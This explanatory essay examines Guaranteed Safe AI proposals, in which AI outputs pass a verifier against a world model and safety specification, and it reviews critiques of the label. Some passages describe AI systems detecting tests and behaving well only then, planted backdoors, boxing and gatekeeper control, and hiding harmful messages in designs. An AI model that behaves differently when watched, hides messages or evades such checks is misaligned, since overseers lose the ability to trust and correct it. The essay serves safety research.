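# Guaranteed-safe AI: what the label requires, and whether limiting an AI to indirect influence is enough

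## The proposal and the dispute over its name

Guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI, is a family of proposals for building AI systems whose outputs take effect only after passing a mathematical check. The check determines what an output could do in the world and compares that with a formal statement of what is acceptable. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, and several specialists in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct.

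The paper grew out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark realised how similar their separate plans were. Two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, described this in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, and stressed that the paper describes what the plans have in common. It is a research programme, and its authors disagree about how to carry it out. Not all of them expect it to succeed. David Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", put the chance that his own version would work in time at about 30%, in a comment on the forum LessWrong listed under *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*.

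### Why testing is not enough

Companies mostly judge an AI system by testing it. Evaluators set it tasks, and "red-teamers" look for inputs that bring out harmful behaviour. A failure is definite evidence of a problem, but finding none is much weaker evidence of safety, because the testers have tried only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was evaluated in detail for months before its release, yet users found ways around its restrictions within a day.

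Tests without failures also build confidence slowly. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, it probably fails less than once per million miles on average. But a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have about a 37% chance of passing the same test. To be 95% confident, the testers would need roughly three million miles without a failure. This assumes that driving conditions stay as they were during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would make the earlier miles weaker evidence of safety.

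An AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested. Someone could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and make it cryptographically hard to find. Or the system could detect features that occur only in tests and behave well when it sees them, which researchers discuss as "deceptive alignment". This worry has become more pressing since 2024. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists as one of its limitations that the models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly admits that the company "cannot make guarantees" about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

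"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) proposes that AI develop as civil engineering did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers came to understand structures in theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade, and an engineer can now calculate what load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. The comparison holds only up to a point, because some of the AI systems the paper covers might act strategically, which bridges cannot do.

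Testing is still useful, and Dalrymple and colleagues want it to continue alongside their own approach. But they claim that tests alone cannot support high confidence in a system that could do catastrophic damage. They think developers need an explicit model of the world and an argument that covers cases nobody has tried to reach that level of confidence.

### One action through the check

In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber gave the example of power infrastructure. He imagined an AI that produces operating plans, along with a calibrated estimate of the chance that a plan would go outside its safety limits, say one in a million.

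An AI controller that runs a regional electricity grid proposes to save fuel by shutting down a 300-megawatt gas unit from 6 to 7 p.m. and relying on wind and a large battery instead. The proposal goes to a gatekeeper rather than straight to the power station. The gatekeeper lets an output take effect only if it has passed the check.

The check needs a world model, meaning a mathematical description of what may happen as a result of the AI's output. Here the model can be very small. The other power stations supply 8,600 megawatts, and the battery can add up to 400. Wind will supply between 1,000 and 1,400, and demand will be between 9,700 and 10,100. The model allows every combination of values within these ranges, without assigning probabilities to them. This is one way to acknowledge that nobody can predict things like the weather or what a few million people will do when they get home.

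It also needs a safety specification, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. In the grid example, the specification is that available supply never falls below demand during the hour. A real one would also set limits on frequency, voltage and the load on each line.

The verifier then tries to prove that the proposal meets the specification in every case the model allows. Here it only has to check the worst case, when wind is lowest and demand is highest. Supply is then 8,600 + 1,000 + 400 = 10,000 megawatts, which is 100 megawatts less than the demand of 10,100, so the proof fails and the gatekeeper blocks the action.

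The controller then proposes a second plan, which keeps the gas unit running at half power. That adds 150 megawatts and brings the worst case to 10,150, so the proof succeeds and the gatekeeper releases the command. The proof covers an hour when low wind coincides with peak demand, even if no such hour has ever been observed. Because the two rarely coincide, the first plan might well have passed a simulation of a thousand ordinary evenings.

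The verifier checks the controller's output without looking inside the controller, so the check would be just as good if the controller were a huge neural network that no one understands. For Dalrymple and colleagues, one feature of the approach is that it does not matter how developers produced the AI, provided that everything it sends out has to pass the verifier. Researchers had long discussed "boxing" a dangerous AI, that is, cutting it off from the world, but a box that lets nothing out is useless. This approach lets an output leave the box if it comes with a proof that the verifier accepts.

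Blocking an action can itself be a problem, because nobody can switch off a power grid while the AI finds a different action. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a moving car, and conclude that such a system needs a trustworthy backup controller. They also suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong. If demand on the night reaches 10,300 megawatts, the proof is still valid for the conditions it assumed, but those conditions no longer hold, and the backup should take over.

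### What a proof is

In a formal proof, each step follows from stated assumptions or earlier steps by fixed rules. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a computer can check one mechanically, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough. People need to trust this checker, but they don't need to understand the AI or follow the proof. The scheme can therefore, in principle, use an AI that nobody trusts, even to write the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid one.

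The obvious objection in 2024 was that proving even simple properties of ordinary software took a great deal of highly specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged this, but they were betting that AI would take over much of the work. Events since then have supported that bet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model took 30 hours to formalise the very long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out in a form that a computer can check.

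But Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers, whose definition is not in doubt. The proof about the grid is about two ranges and a sum. No proof checker can determine whether wind power will stay above 1,000 megawatts, and proving theorems faster does not change that.

### Safety without shared values

The grid controller passed its check without any concern for people, and possibly without any understanding of what electricity is for. The specification ruled out one kind of bad outcome and allowed any behavior that avoided it.

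Ambitious value alignment is a much larger undertaking, which means making an AI's goals match human values so fully that people could trust it to act freely, even in situations nobody foresaw when they built it. A well-aligned controller would notice and care that its plan left a hospital dependent on a single fragile line, even if no one had written a rule about hospitals, whereas the checked controller will protect the hospital only if the specification covers it. Davidad has said he is less concerned with getting an AI to value what its stakeholders value than with building very powerful AI that probably does not lead to catastrophe. GS AI is attractive largely because it seems to offer a way to build such AI without waiting for value alignment.

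How much this matters depends on how capable the system is, and in 2024 people debating it often used Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as shorthand for capability. Anthropic had introduced the levels in September 2023, modelling them loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. Dalrymple and colleagues summarised ASL-2 as covering systems with early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 as covering those that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some low-level autonomy. ASL-4 and above had no detailed definition but referred broadly to human-level and superhuman intelligence.

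Anthropic no longer uses the scale that way. In October 2024 it redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards, whereas the term had previously covered models too. In a post about a rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, but it has since given up on doing so. The current policy keeps the term for protections already in place, and for more capable future systems it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. Anthropic now rates models against particular dangers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

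There is therefore no official answer today to whether a given model is "ASL-4". In the 2024 debate, the phrase is best read as "about as capable as a person, or more so", and even that is blurry because models' abilities are so uneven. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 well below the company's own researchers and engineers two months before the model's successor formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

### The dispute

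An AI that talks to millions of people could do harm by changing their opinions, even if it controlled no machines. In a 2024 discussion of the paper, davidad proposed a rule to address this. He wrote that, until someone solves ambitious value alignment, it seemed plausible that systems at ASL-4 or above should have no influence on people's minds except through "the system's pre-agreed goals being achieved in the world". Under this rule, an AI could design a better power station, and the resulting cheap electricity might change how people think, but the AI could not chat with them. He thought that enormous economic growth was possible under this restriction. Joe Collman, another participant, replied that the rule would still let a malicious superintelligence manipulate people indirectly, and that this was "not the level of assurance I want" from something with "guaranteed safe" in its name.

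Collman said the research direction was plausibly useful and deserved more work, but objected to the label. The 2024 paper partly answers this objection, because it never promises certainty. It allows a guarantee to take the form of a limit on the probability of harm, and an engineer can reasonably guarantee "one in a million, given these assumptions". But the rule about influence comes with no number. It allows an AI to affect people in only one way, and nobody has calculated how much harm the AI could still do in that way. Davidad himself noted that harmful messages could be hidden in the details of an engineering design, and expected that the right training would bring the risk down "to an acceptable level". He may be right, but he was predicting the result of an experiment he still wanted to fund.

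The guarantee for the grid is easy to state. It covers having enough electricity for an hour, but not prices or hospitals, and it holds without exception as long as two ranges and a few fixed figures that somebody chose also hold. For a superhuman system that is allowed to influence people's minds only through its work, someone would have to define which changes of mind count as harm, supply a model of how people form beliefs, and show whether the result is a proof, a probability or only a hope.

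## What a quantitative safety guarantee claims

The check on the grid controller gave a yes-or-no answer to whether supply covers demand in every case the model allows. The general definition of GS AI is looser. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together. They add three criteria.

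The specification has to encode society's risk criteria, meaning how much risk of each kind of harm people have agreed to tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should "ideally" set these limits, but they don't require it, so a developer who sets the limits alone can still meet the definition.

The verifier has to provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof, a bound on a probability, an "asymptotic guarantee" (one that would become exact if a computer could run forever) or some "other comparable assurance", a phrase that could cover many kinds of guarantee.

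The world model has to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also overapproximate them, meaning it may include outcomes that can't occur but must include every outcome that can. The grid model did this by combining the lowest wind with the highest demand, whether or not the two ever occur together. Which effects are relevant depends on the specification. The grid model didn't need to include hospitals, because its specification was only about megawatts.

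### The definition in symbols

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues restate the definition mathematically. Let *A* be the set of actions the system can take, *S* the set of states the world can be in, and *O* the set of observations the system can receive. For any set *X*, Δ(*X*) is the set of probability distributions over *X*, and P(*X*) is the set of all its subsets. A GS AI system then has four parts, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩:

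- π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). The policy π is the AI's way of acting. It takes the history of observations and actions, plus the latest observation, and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). The world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe and what state the world will be in next.
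- ψ : Π × M → [0,1]. The specification ψ gives a score between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a policy with a world model, where Π and M are the sets of all policies and all models.
- V : Π × M → P([0,1]). The verifier V computes or estimates that score and returns a set of values, such as the interval from 0 to 0.02.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) "lies in some permissible set".

The world model returns a *set* of distributions because the people who build it often don't know the odds. If they do, the set can contain a single distribution. Otherwise it contains many, and the verifier has to account for all of them. The scores stop at 1 because Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to be able to satisfy a specification completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising.

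In the grid example, let ψ be the highest probability of a shortage that the model allows. The model has ranges for wind and demand but no probabilities, so it allows a distribution in which the worst combination is certain to happen. ψ is therefore 1 for the plan that shuts the gas unit down and 0 for the plan that keeps it at half power.

Now suppose the engineers conclude from weather records that wind falls below 1,100 megawatts in at most 2% of such hours, and they add this to the model. The shutdown plan runs short only when wind is below 1,100 megawatts, so ψ drops from 1 to 0.02 even though the plan hasn't changed. Whether the gatekeeper should now release the plan depends on the permissible set, which Dalrymple and colleagues leave undefined.

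The appendix is also weaker than the definition in words, because it mentions neither society's risk criteria nor the duty to model every relevant effect. It also allows an "anytime" verifier, which never finishes but keeps improving its estimates. For such a verifier, the appendix requires that V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′, so the set of values can never shrink over time. This is probably a slip, because an interval that closes in on the right answer should shrink. Shrinking is also useful because once the interval lies within acceptable limits, it stays there.

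### Proofs, bounds and estimates

Nora Ammann later explained what sorts of guarantee the definition allows, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

A yes-or-no proof shows that a statement is true, for example that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. Such a proof is possible only if the statement holds without exception in the model.

A sound bound establishes that a probability is no higher than a stated figure. Ammann's example is a guarantee of at most a 1% chance that some subsystem's temperature will exceed 15°C during operation. The true chance may be much lower than 1%, but according to the model it can't be higher.

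A convergent estimate comes from a computation that would reach the correct answer, or a firm bound, if it ran for long enough. Someone may "currently expect" the bound to be 1%, but this figure could be wrong because the computation may have missed whole clusters of outcomes. Ammann argues, correctly, that such an estimate at least becomes more trustworthy with more computation, but we still wouldn't know how trustworthy the current figure is.

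For example, a verifier might check every combination of equipment faults to find those that would black out the grid. With 40 components, each either working or broken, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and a computer that checks a million per second would finish in about 13 days. With 80 components, it would need about 38 billion years.

Both searches would eventually cover every case. After a month, the search of the smaller grid is complete, but the search of the larger one has covered only about two trillionths of the combinations. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on how bad a blackout can be, and the worst blackout found so far gives only a lower bound.

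The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British state agency where davidad worked, has nonetheless accepted the weaker kind of guarantee in one part of Safeguarded AI, its programme for this research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the agency widened that part beyond sound bounds to include estimates with "merely asymptotic" guarantees, provided that they incorporate adversarial training, in which developers search for failures and train against them.

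### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random, to cover more cases |
| 4 | Uses the system's responses to choose new inputs that might fool it (black-box fuzzing) |
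| 5 | Does the same, but also looks at the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) |
| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but looks first where problems seem most likely |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much it has covered at any given time |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be a proof that it is zero |
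| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10, but a system can meet the paper's definition of GS AI with a weaker one. Levels 6 and 7, where Ammann places convergent estimates, fit the words "asymptotic guarantee" in the definition. The paper rejects levels 1 to 5, which are forms of testing, as a source of high assurance.

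Level 8 also needs care, because covering most cases is different from bounding the probability of failure. Verifying 99.9% of the possible situations gives no information about the other 0.1%, which may contain all the failures. The risk is small if those situations arise rarely and by chance, but an attacker would look for them on purpose.

Level 10 matters less than its position suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a computer can check it.

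### Small errors over many steps

Even a proof that the probability of failure is zero is only a proof about the model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model itself. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps. Then people should believe that the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

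(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a million steps and an ε of one in a million, the probability of no failure is about 37%. The calculation is the same as for the self-driving car that averages one failure per million miles. With an ε of one in a billion, the probability rises to about 99.9%. To be 99% confident of no failure over a million steps, the engineers would need an ε of about one in a hundred million.

These figures are minimums. If the figure is 37%, the proof supports no more than 37% confidence that the system is safe. It doesn't mean that the system will fail 63% of the time, because a model can be wrong about something harmless.

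Whether a per-step error rate is good depends on the length of a step. A controller that acts once an hour takes 114 years to reach a million steps, while one that acts once a second takes under 12 days. An error rate of one in a million per step would therefore be excellent for the first controller and poor for the second.

The formula also assumes that the chance of an error at each step stays below ε whatever happened earlier. If the engineers know only the overall chance for each step, they can guarantee only that the probability of avoiding every error is at least 1 − *n*ε. For an ε of one in a billion this minimum is still 99.9%, but for one in a million it is zero, because the errors could be arranged so that one of them is bound to happen.

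Model error can easily be much larger than the bound that the verifier proves. For example, a verifier might prove that the chance of a violation over the whole million steps is at most one in a million, using a model with an ε of one in a billion. The chance that the model goes wrong at some step is then up to one in a thousand. A developer who advertised "one in a million" would be leaving out a risk that could be a thousand times larger.

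One possible remedy is to deploy the system for a short time and verify it again before continuing. This helps only if the engineers learn something between runs, such as where the model was wrong. Otherwise, with an ε of one in a million, confidence is 99% for a single run of 10,000 steps but falls to the same 37% over a hundred such runs in a row.

Ammann describes another remedy, the "black-box simplex" architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety. Errors in the model still accumulate, but they do harm only if they take the system beyond recovery before the cautious controller can act.

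The value of ε still has to come from evidence about how well the model matches the world, and no proof within the model can provide it.

### How little can qualify

Suppose a verifier proves that a system has at most a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. This is a sound bound, at level 9. Under the appendix, the system qualifies if somebody declares 30% permissible. Under the definition in words, only society's risk criteria could disqualify it, and they may not exist yet. In the extreme case, a verifier could always return the interval from 0 to 1, which is never wrong and takes no computation but is useless.

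A trivial specification is a bigger problem. A developer could specify that the grid controller never sends a message longer than one megabyte, and prove it. The criterion about the world model would not rule this out, because the model has to cover only effects relevant to the specification, and hardly anything is relevant to message length. A narrower specification therefore also makes the modelling easier. Again, the only protection is the requirement that the specification encode society's risk criteria.

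The definition explicitly includes asymptotic guarantees, so an estimate that converges to the true value qualifies even if the size of its error is unknown. The verifier for the 80-component grid could meet this criterion on its first day.

Dalrymple and colleagues were describing a family of research plans, so a broad definition is reasonable. A bridge with a posted limit of three tonnes has a load rating, even though it is unsafe for lorries. But "guaranteed safe" sounds like a judgement that the system is safe, while the definition mostly concerns the kind of argument offered for it. To judge the system, people need to know the figure, the specification, the period covered and the assumptions behind the model.

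### Does "guaranteed" mean zero failures?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) accuses advocates of promising too much, because he believes they expect proofs that can effectively guarantee "failure rates of 0%" for complex AI software in the physical world. He points out that when engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail or a drone to crash, they treat the results as estimates, not guarantees. He would find the case for formal models much more reasonable if its supporters wanted only rough estimates, but these would also be less useful. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time, for example, is far less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

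Ammann replies that this is a false choice between complete certainty and estimates with no guarantee at all, and that GS AI "does not promise '100% safety'". Ammann is right about the 2024 paper, which explicitly allows bounds above zero. Dickson was also criticising *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, an earlier and bolder paper by two of the 2024 paper's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. A commenter on Dickson's essay complained that it treats the two proposals as essentially the same.

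Still, Dickson didn't invent the stronger claim. In a comment under Ammann's post, Omohundro wrote that a complex system without a formal proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe, and that any approach that works against powerful AIs must use formal methods. Someone who reads this alongside the phrase "guaranteed safe" could easily conclude that a proof is enough to show that a system is safe.

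Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, raised a different objection in the same discussion. He considers it "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and informative, or that people will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. If he is right, a sound verifier will usually return the useless interval from 0 to 1 for the systems that matter. He supports monitoring systems while they run, but says this would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee.

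The remark about monitoring is the weaker part of his case, since a guarantee that rests on assumptions gives us a reason to monitor whether they hold. His doubt about informative bounds is much harder to answer, and answering it requires producing such a bound for a system people care about, rather than a general argument.

Another commenter, who works on GS AI, thinks of it as a few layers of "Swiss cheese", the safety engineer's image for imperfect defences whose holes don't line up, and calls the name a misnomer because "guarantee" doesn't suggest Swiss cheese. That seems fair. Ammann's reply defends the definition against Dickson's charge, but it does so by letting "guarantee" cover anything from a proof to an unfinished estimate.

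### What AI theorem proving has changed

seL4, a verified kernel (the central program of an operating system), is the standard example of how laborious proofs about software used to be. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, reverifying the kernel took about a person-year. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, noted that most of industry did without such proofs, but expected AI to change this.

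Dalrymple and colleagues proposed automating the work cautiously, by training an AI only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. The AI would learn little about the outside world, which would limit its potential for seeking power.

Developers went ahead without such a system. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to software testing because he struggled to make proofs work for large programs. He says the "step change" came with the general-purpose models of late 2025, and in his own case with Claude Opus 4.5. With its help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, which he had never used before.

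Some limits remain. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* describes programming tasks where the code passes its tests but no machine-checked verdict is available within the budget. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the outlook for methods that search every state of a system. AI does not reduce the number of fault combinations in the grid with 80 components, but it can help by finding an argument that covers them all at once, as the worst-case sum did for wind and demand.

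The larger problem is that a checker can't detect a mistake in the specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in ordinary programming. They built a formal specification and a verified solution for each of 500 real software issues with known fixes, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve the issues under different conditions.

Without a specification, the model's code passed the hidden tests for 85% of the issues, but only 58% survived when AI auditors looked for inputs on which the code behaved differently from the known fix. When the researchers supplied a correct formal specification, the pass rate on the hidden tests rose to 95%. Part of this gain came from the specification showing the model which functions to change, but the specification still added about seven percentage points compared with a model that already had this information.

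When the model had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, the success rate stayed at about 85%. Requiring a proof made almost no difference to that rate, and the obstacle was the specifications. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit, and the most common fault was constraining only part of the required behaviour. A grid specification would have this fault if it set the megawatts correctly but omitted voltage. The auditors were also AI models, so Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence, not proof.

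These were fixes to existing programs, for which people had already written tests and a correct answer. Neither exists for checking the specification of a system that acts in the world. The trivial specification may therefore be a more practical problem than it seems, because a capable model can write a milder version of it while trying to do the job properly.

Those who run the research have reached a similar conclusion. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a new statement of the ARIA programme's aims, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever people must still take on trust after the checker has run. AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, so ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training models into tools for modelling and verification. Some of these tools are meant to help people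 examine specifications, for instance by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions.

Making proofs easier to produce may also improve the specifications themselves. In a comment on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a reader argues that verification doesn't show whether people wrote down the right statement, but that easier proofs let them revise it and try again many times. An engineer who can see the consequences of each version within minutes will probably catch more mistakes than one who waits a year for each proof. Yet the model in the SWE-Proof experiment could also call the verifier as it worked, and its specifications still left out rules. The verifier could not detect these omissions because it only checked the code against the rules it was given.

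## Whether a guarantee about a model holds in the world

Suppose the grid controller's specification is complete, and the verifier has proved that the half-power plan meets it. To conclude that the lights will stay on, the engineers need four premises:

1. The plan meets the specification in every outcome the model allows.
2. The model allows every outcome that can really happen and that matters to the specification.
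3. The quantities in the model match the things they are named after, so that "supply" means power that actually reaches customers.
4. The equipment that runs is the equipment the model describes, and it carries out the plan that the verifier checked.

The proof shows only that the plan meets the specification inside the model. People have to support the other claims, about power stations, meters and weather, with measurements and inspections.

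Most of the dispute is about whether the model leaves anything out. Let *W* be the set of outcomes that can really follow an action, *M* the set the model allows, and *S* the set the specification accepts. The verifier proves that *M* ⊆ *S*, meaning that everything in *M* is also in *S*. If *W* ⊆ *M* as well, then *W* ⊆ *S*, and the action is safe. But if *W* contains an outcome missing from *M*, even a rigorous proof does not cover that outcome.

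### Accuracy without precision

A model for which *W* ⊆ *M* holds is a sound overapproximation, which the definition of GS AI asks for where feasible. Researchers in formal methods call a model sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a safety guarantee needs soundness but can often do without completeness. It gives the example of a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50, which is vague but can still be true.

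Suppose, for example, that the cells in the grid's battery must stay below 50°C. The engineers know that the air in the battery hall will be at most 30°C, and that an hour of discharging leaves the cells between 8 and 14 degrees warmer than the air. In the worst case the cells reach 44°C, so the proof succeeds. The model also allows the hall to be at minus 60°C, which is unrealistic but harmless, because a plan that is safe in every situation the model allows is also safe in the real ones, which are among them.

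A model that predicted a cell temperature of exactly 41.3°C would be more informative, but it would be false if the cells reached 43°C. The vaguer model can also be false if nobody thought of ageing cells when building it. If some of those cells warm by 25 degrees, they will reach 55°C in a hall at 30°C, a case the proof doesn't cover.

An assumption can also be too vague to prove a plan safe. If the engineers can say only that the hall stays below 40°C, the worst case rises to 54°C and the proof fails. The gatekeeper will then block the plan even on an evening when the hall is at 22°C.

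The range for the hall's temperature, like those for wind and demand, comes with no probabilities, which is called nondeterminism. An engineer could instead assume that all temperatures between 10°C and 40°C are equally likely. Even with the largest warming, 14 degrees, the cells pass their limit only when the hall is above 36°C, which would have a probability of about 13%. But nobody has checked this assumption, and the calculation treats the hour of discharge as random, whereas the controller chooses it. If the controller mostly discharges the cells on hot afternoons, perhaps because electricity prices peak then, the true probability could be close to 100%. A proof that covers the whole range holds whichever hour the controller picks, which makes nondeterminism useful against a system that may be acting strategically.

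### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | An AI that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature |
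| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, perhaps written by AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits narrow claims about software. If a program can never output a number above 400, that remains true regardless of the weather. One system can mix levels, using rigorous models of its sensors and less rigorous ones of the society around it.

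Level 4 led to an argument about physics in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Steve Omohundro maintained that the known laws of physics already cover everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has models grounded in them. Another commenter answered that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not work out how water freezes under pressure. This commenter argued that in practice, engineers measure how materials behave and then overbuild to dampen the effects they can't model. Overbuilding is a kind of overapproximation, but engineers choose the margins from experience rather than deriving them from physics.

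Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which people have to learn from observation.

### People who may do anything in this set

The grid model already includes people, because its range for demand is a claim about what a few million of them will do. Such claims can be reliable when people act independently. Suppose each of a million households independently has a 5% chance of running a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. The expected demand is 100 megawatts and the standard deviation is under half a megawatt, so demand is very unlikely to fall outside a range of 95 to 105 megawatts.

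If the model lets each household do anything, it has to allow for all million kettles being on at once, which would draw 2,000 megawatts. The half-power plan had 50 megawatts to spare and would fail, as would most affordable plans. But the narrow range is unsound if something makes people act together, such as the end of a popular television programme or a message that reaches all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is highly accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which gives each person a set of possible behaviours. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every combination of those behaviours.

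Choosing the set is difficult. If it includes everything a person could do, it includes an operator switching off the gatekeeper, and hardly any useful specification will hold. If it is smaller, somebody has to show that real people will stay inside it, including people affected by the AI's output, which is a psychological question that a theorem prover can't settle.

Ammann largely accepts this limit. She thinks the approach suits problems such as managing electricity grids and supply chains better than problems that depend on individual actions that don't average out. She doesn't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots. A commenter under her post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Nobody has published one, which is a serious gap for any guarantee about a system that might influence people.

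### Approximate models and missing measurements

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, which only roughly describe the world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the physical process of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

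The reply is that a model doesn't have to be exact. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play in a simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, so the developers approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could still beat most people. This is evidence that a rough model can be useful, but it doesn't show that one can be sound. A robot can win matches while misjudging one shot in fifty, but a safety proof would have to cover the misjudged shots too. Ammann acknowledges that the springs had no certified error bound.

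Dickson's next objection is about scale. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Simulating a person would also require measuring their initial state. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that resolution would need about 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson concludes that the measurements needed for a guarantee about people's bodies or minds won't be available in the near term.

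This objection would be decisive if the model had to predict exactly what happens to a particular person. Ammann replies that many guarantees need much less. She argues that to show a virus can't infect people, it is enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and to model a patch of membrane about 200 nanometres across. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. This test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, as expected from an overapproximation.

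The example answers the point about initial conditions, but also shows how easily a model can leave something out. Dickson had mentioned that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, so the sequence wouldn't have to get through the membrane by itself. Ammann's check might therefore be sound as proof that a virus can't enter human cells, but not as proof that its DNA is harmless.

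Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a real machine matches the one described in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but accepts that they work only if the hardware is trustworthy. Dickson is right that checking the hardware requires physical inspection, which he expects AI companies to resist.

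### Has the problem only moved?

In a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made the complaint more generally. He said that with a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

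Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because critics can challenge a written assumption, but writing it down is not evidence that it is true. The two activities are also closer than Hatfield-Dodds suggests, since the engineers need a list of everything that could go wrong to judge whether *W* ⊆ *M*.

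He also objected that no tool can usefully verify the weights of even a small language model, which has a few billion. Ammann mostly agrees, but rightly replies that GS AI doesn't need such proofs, because it checks only the outputs.

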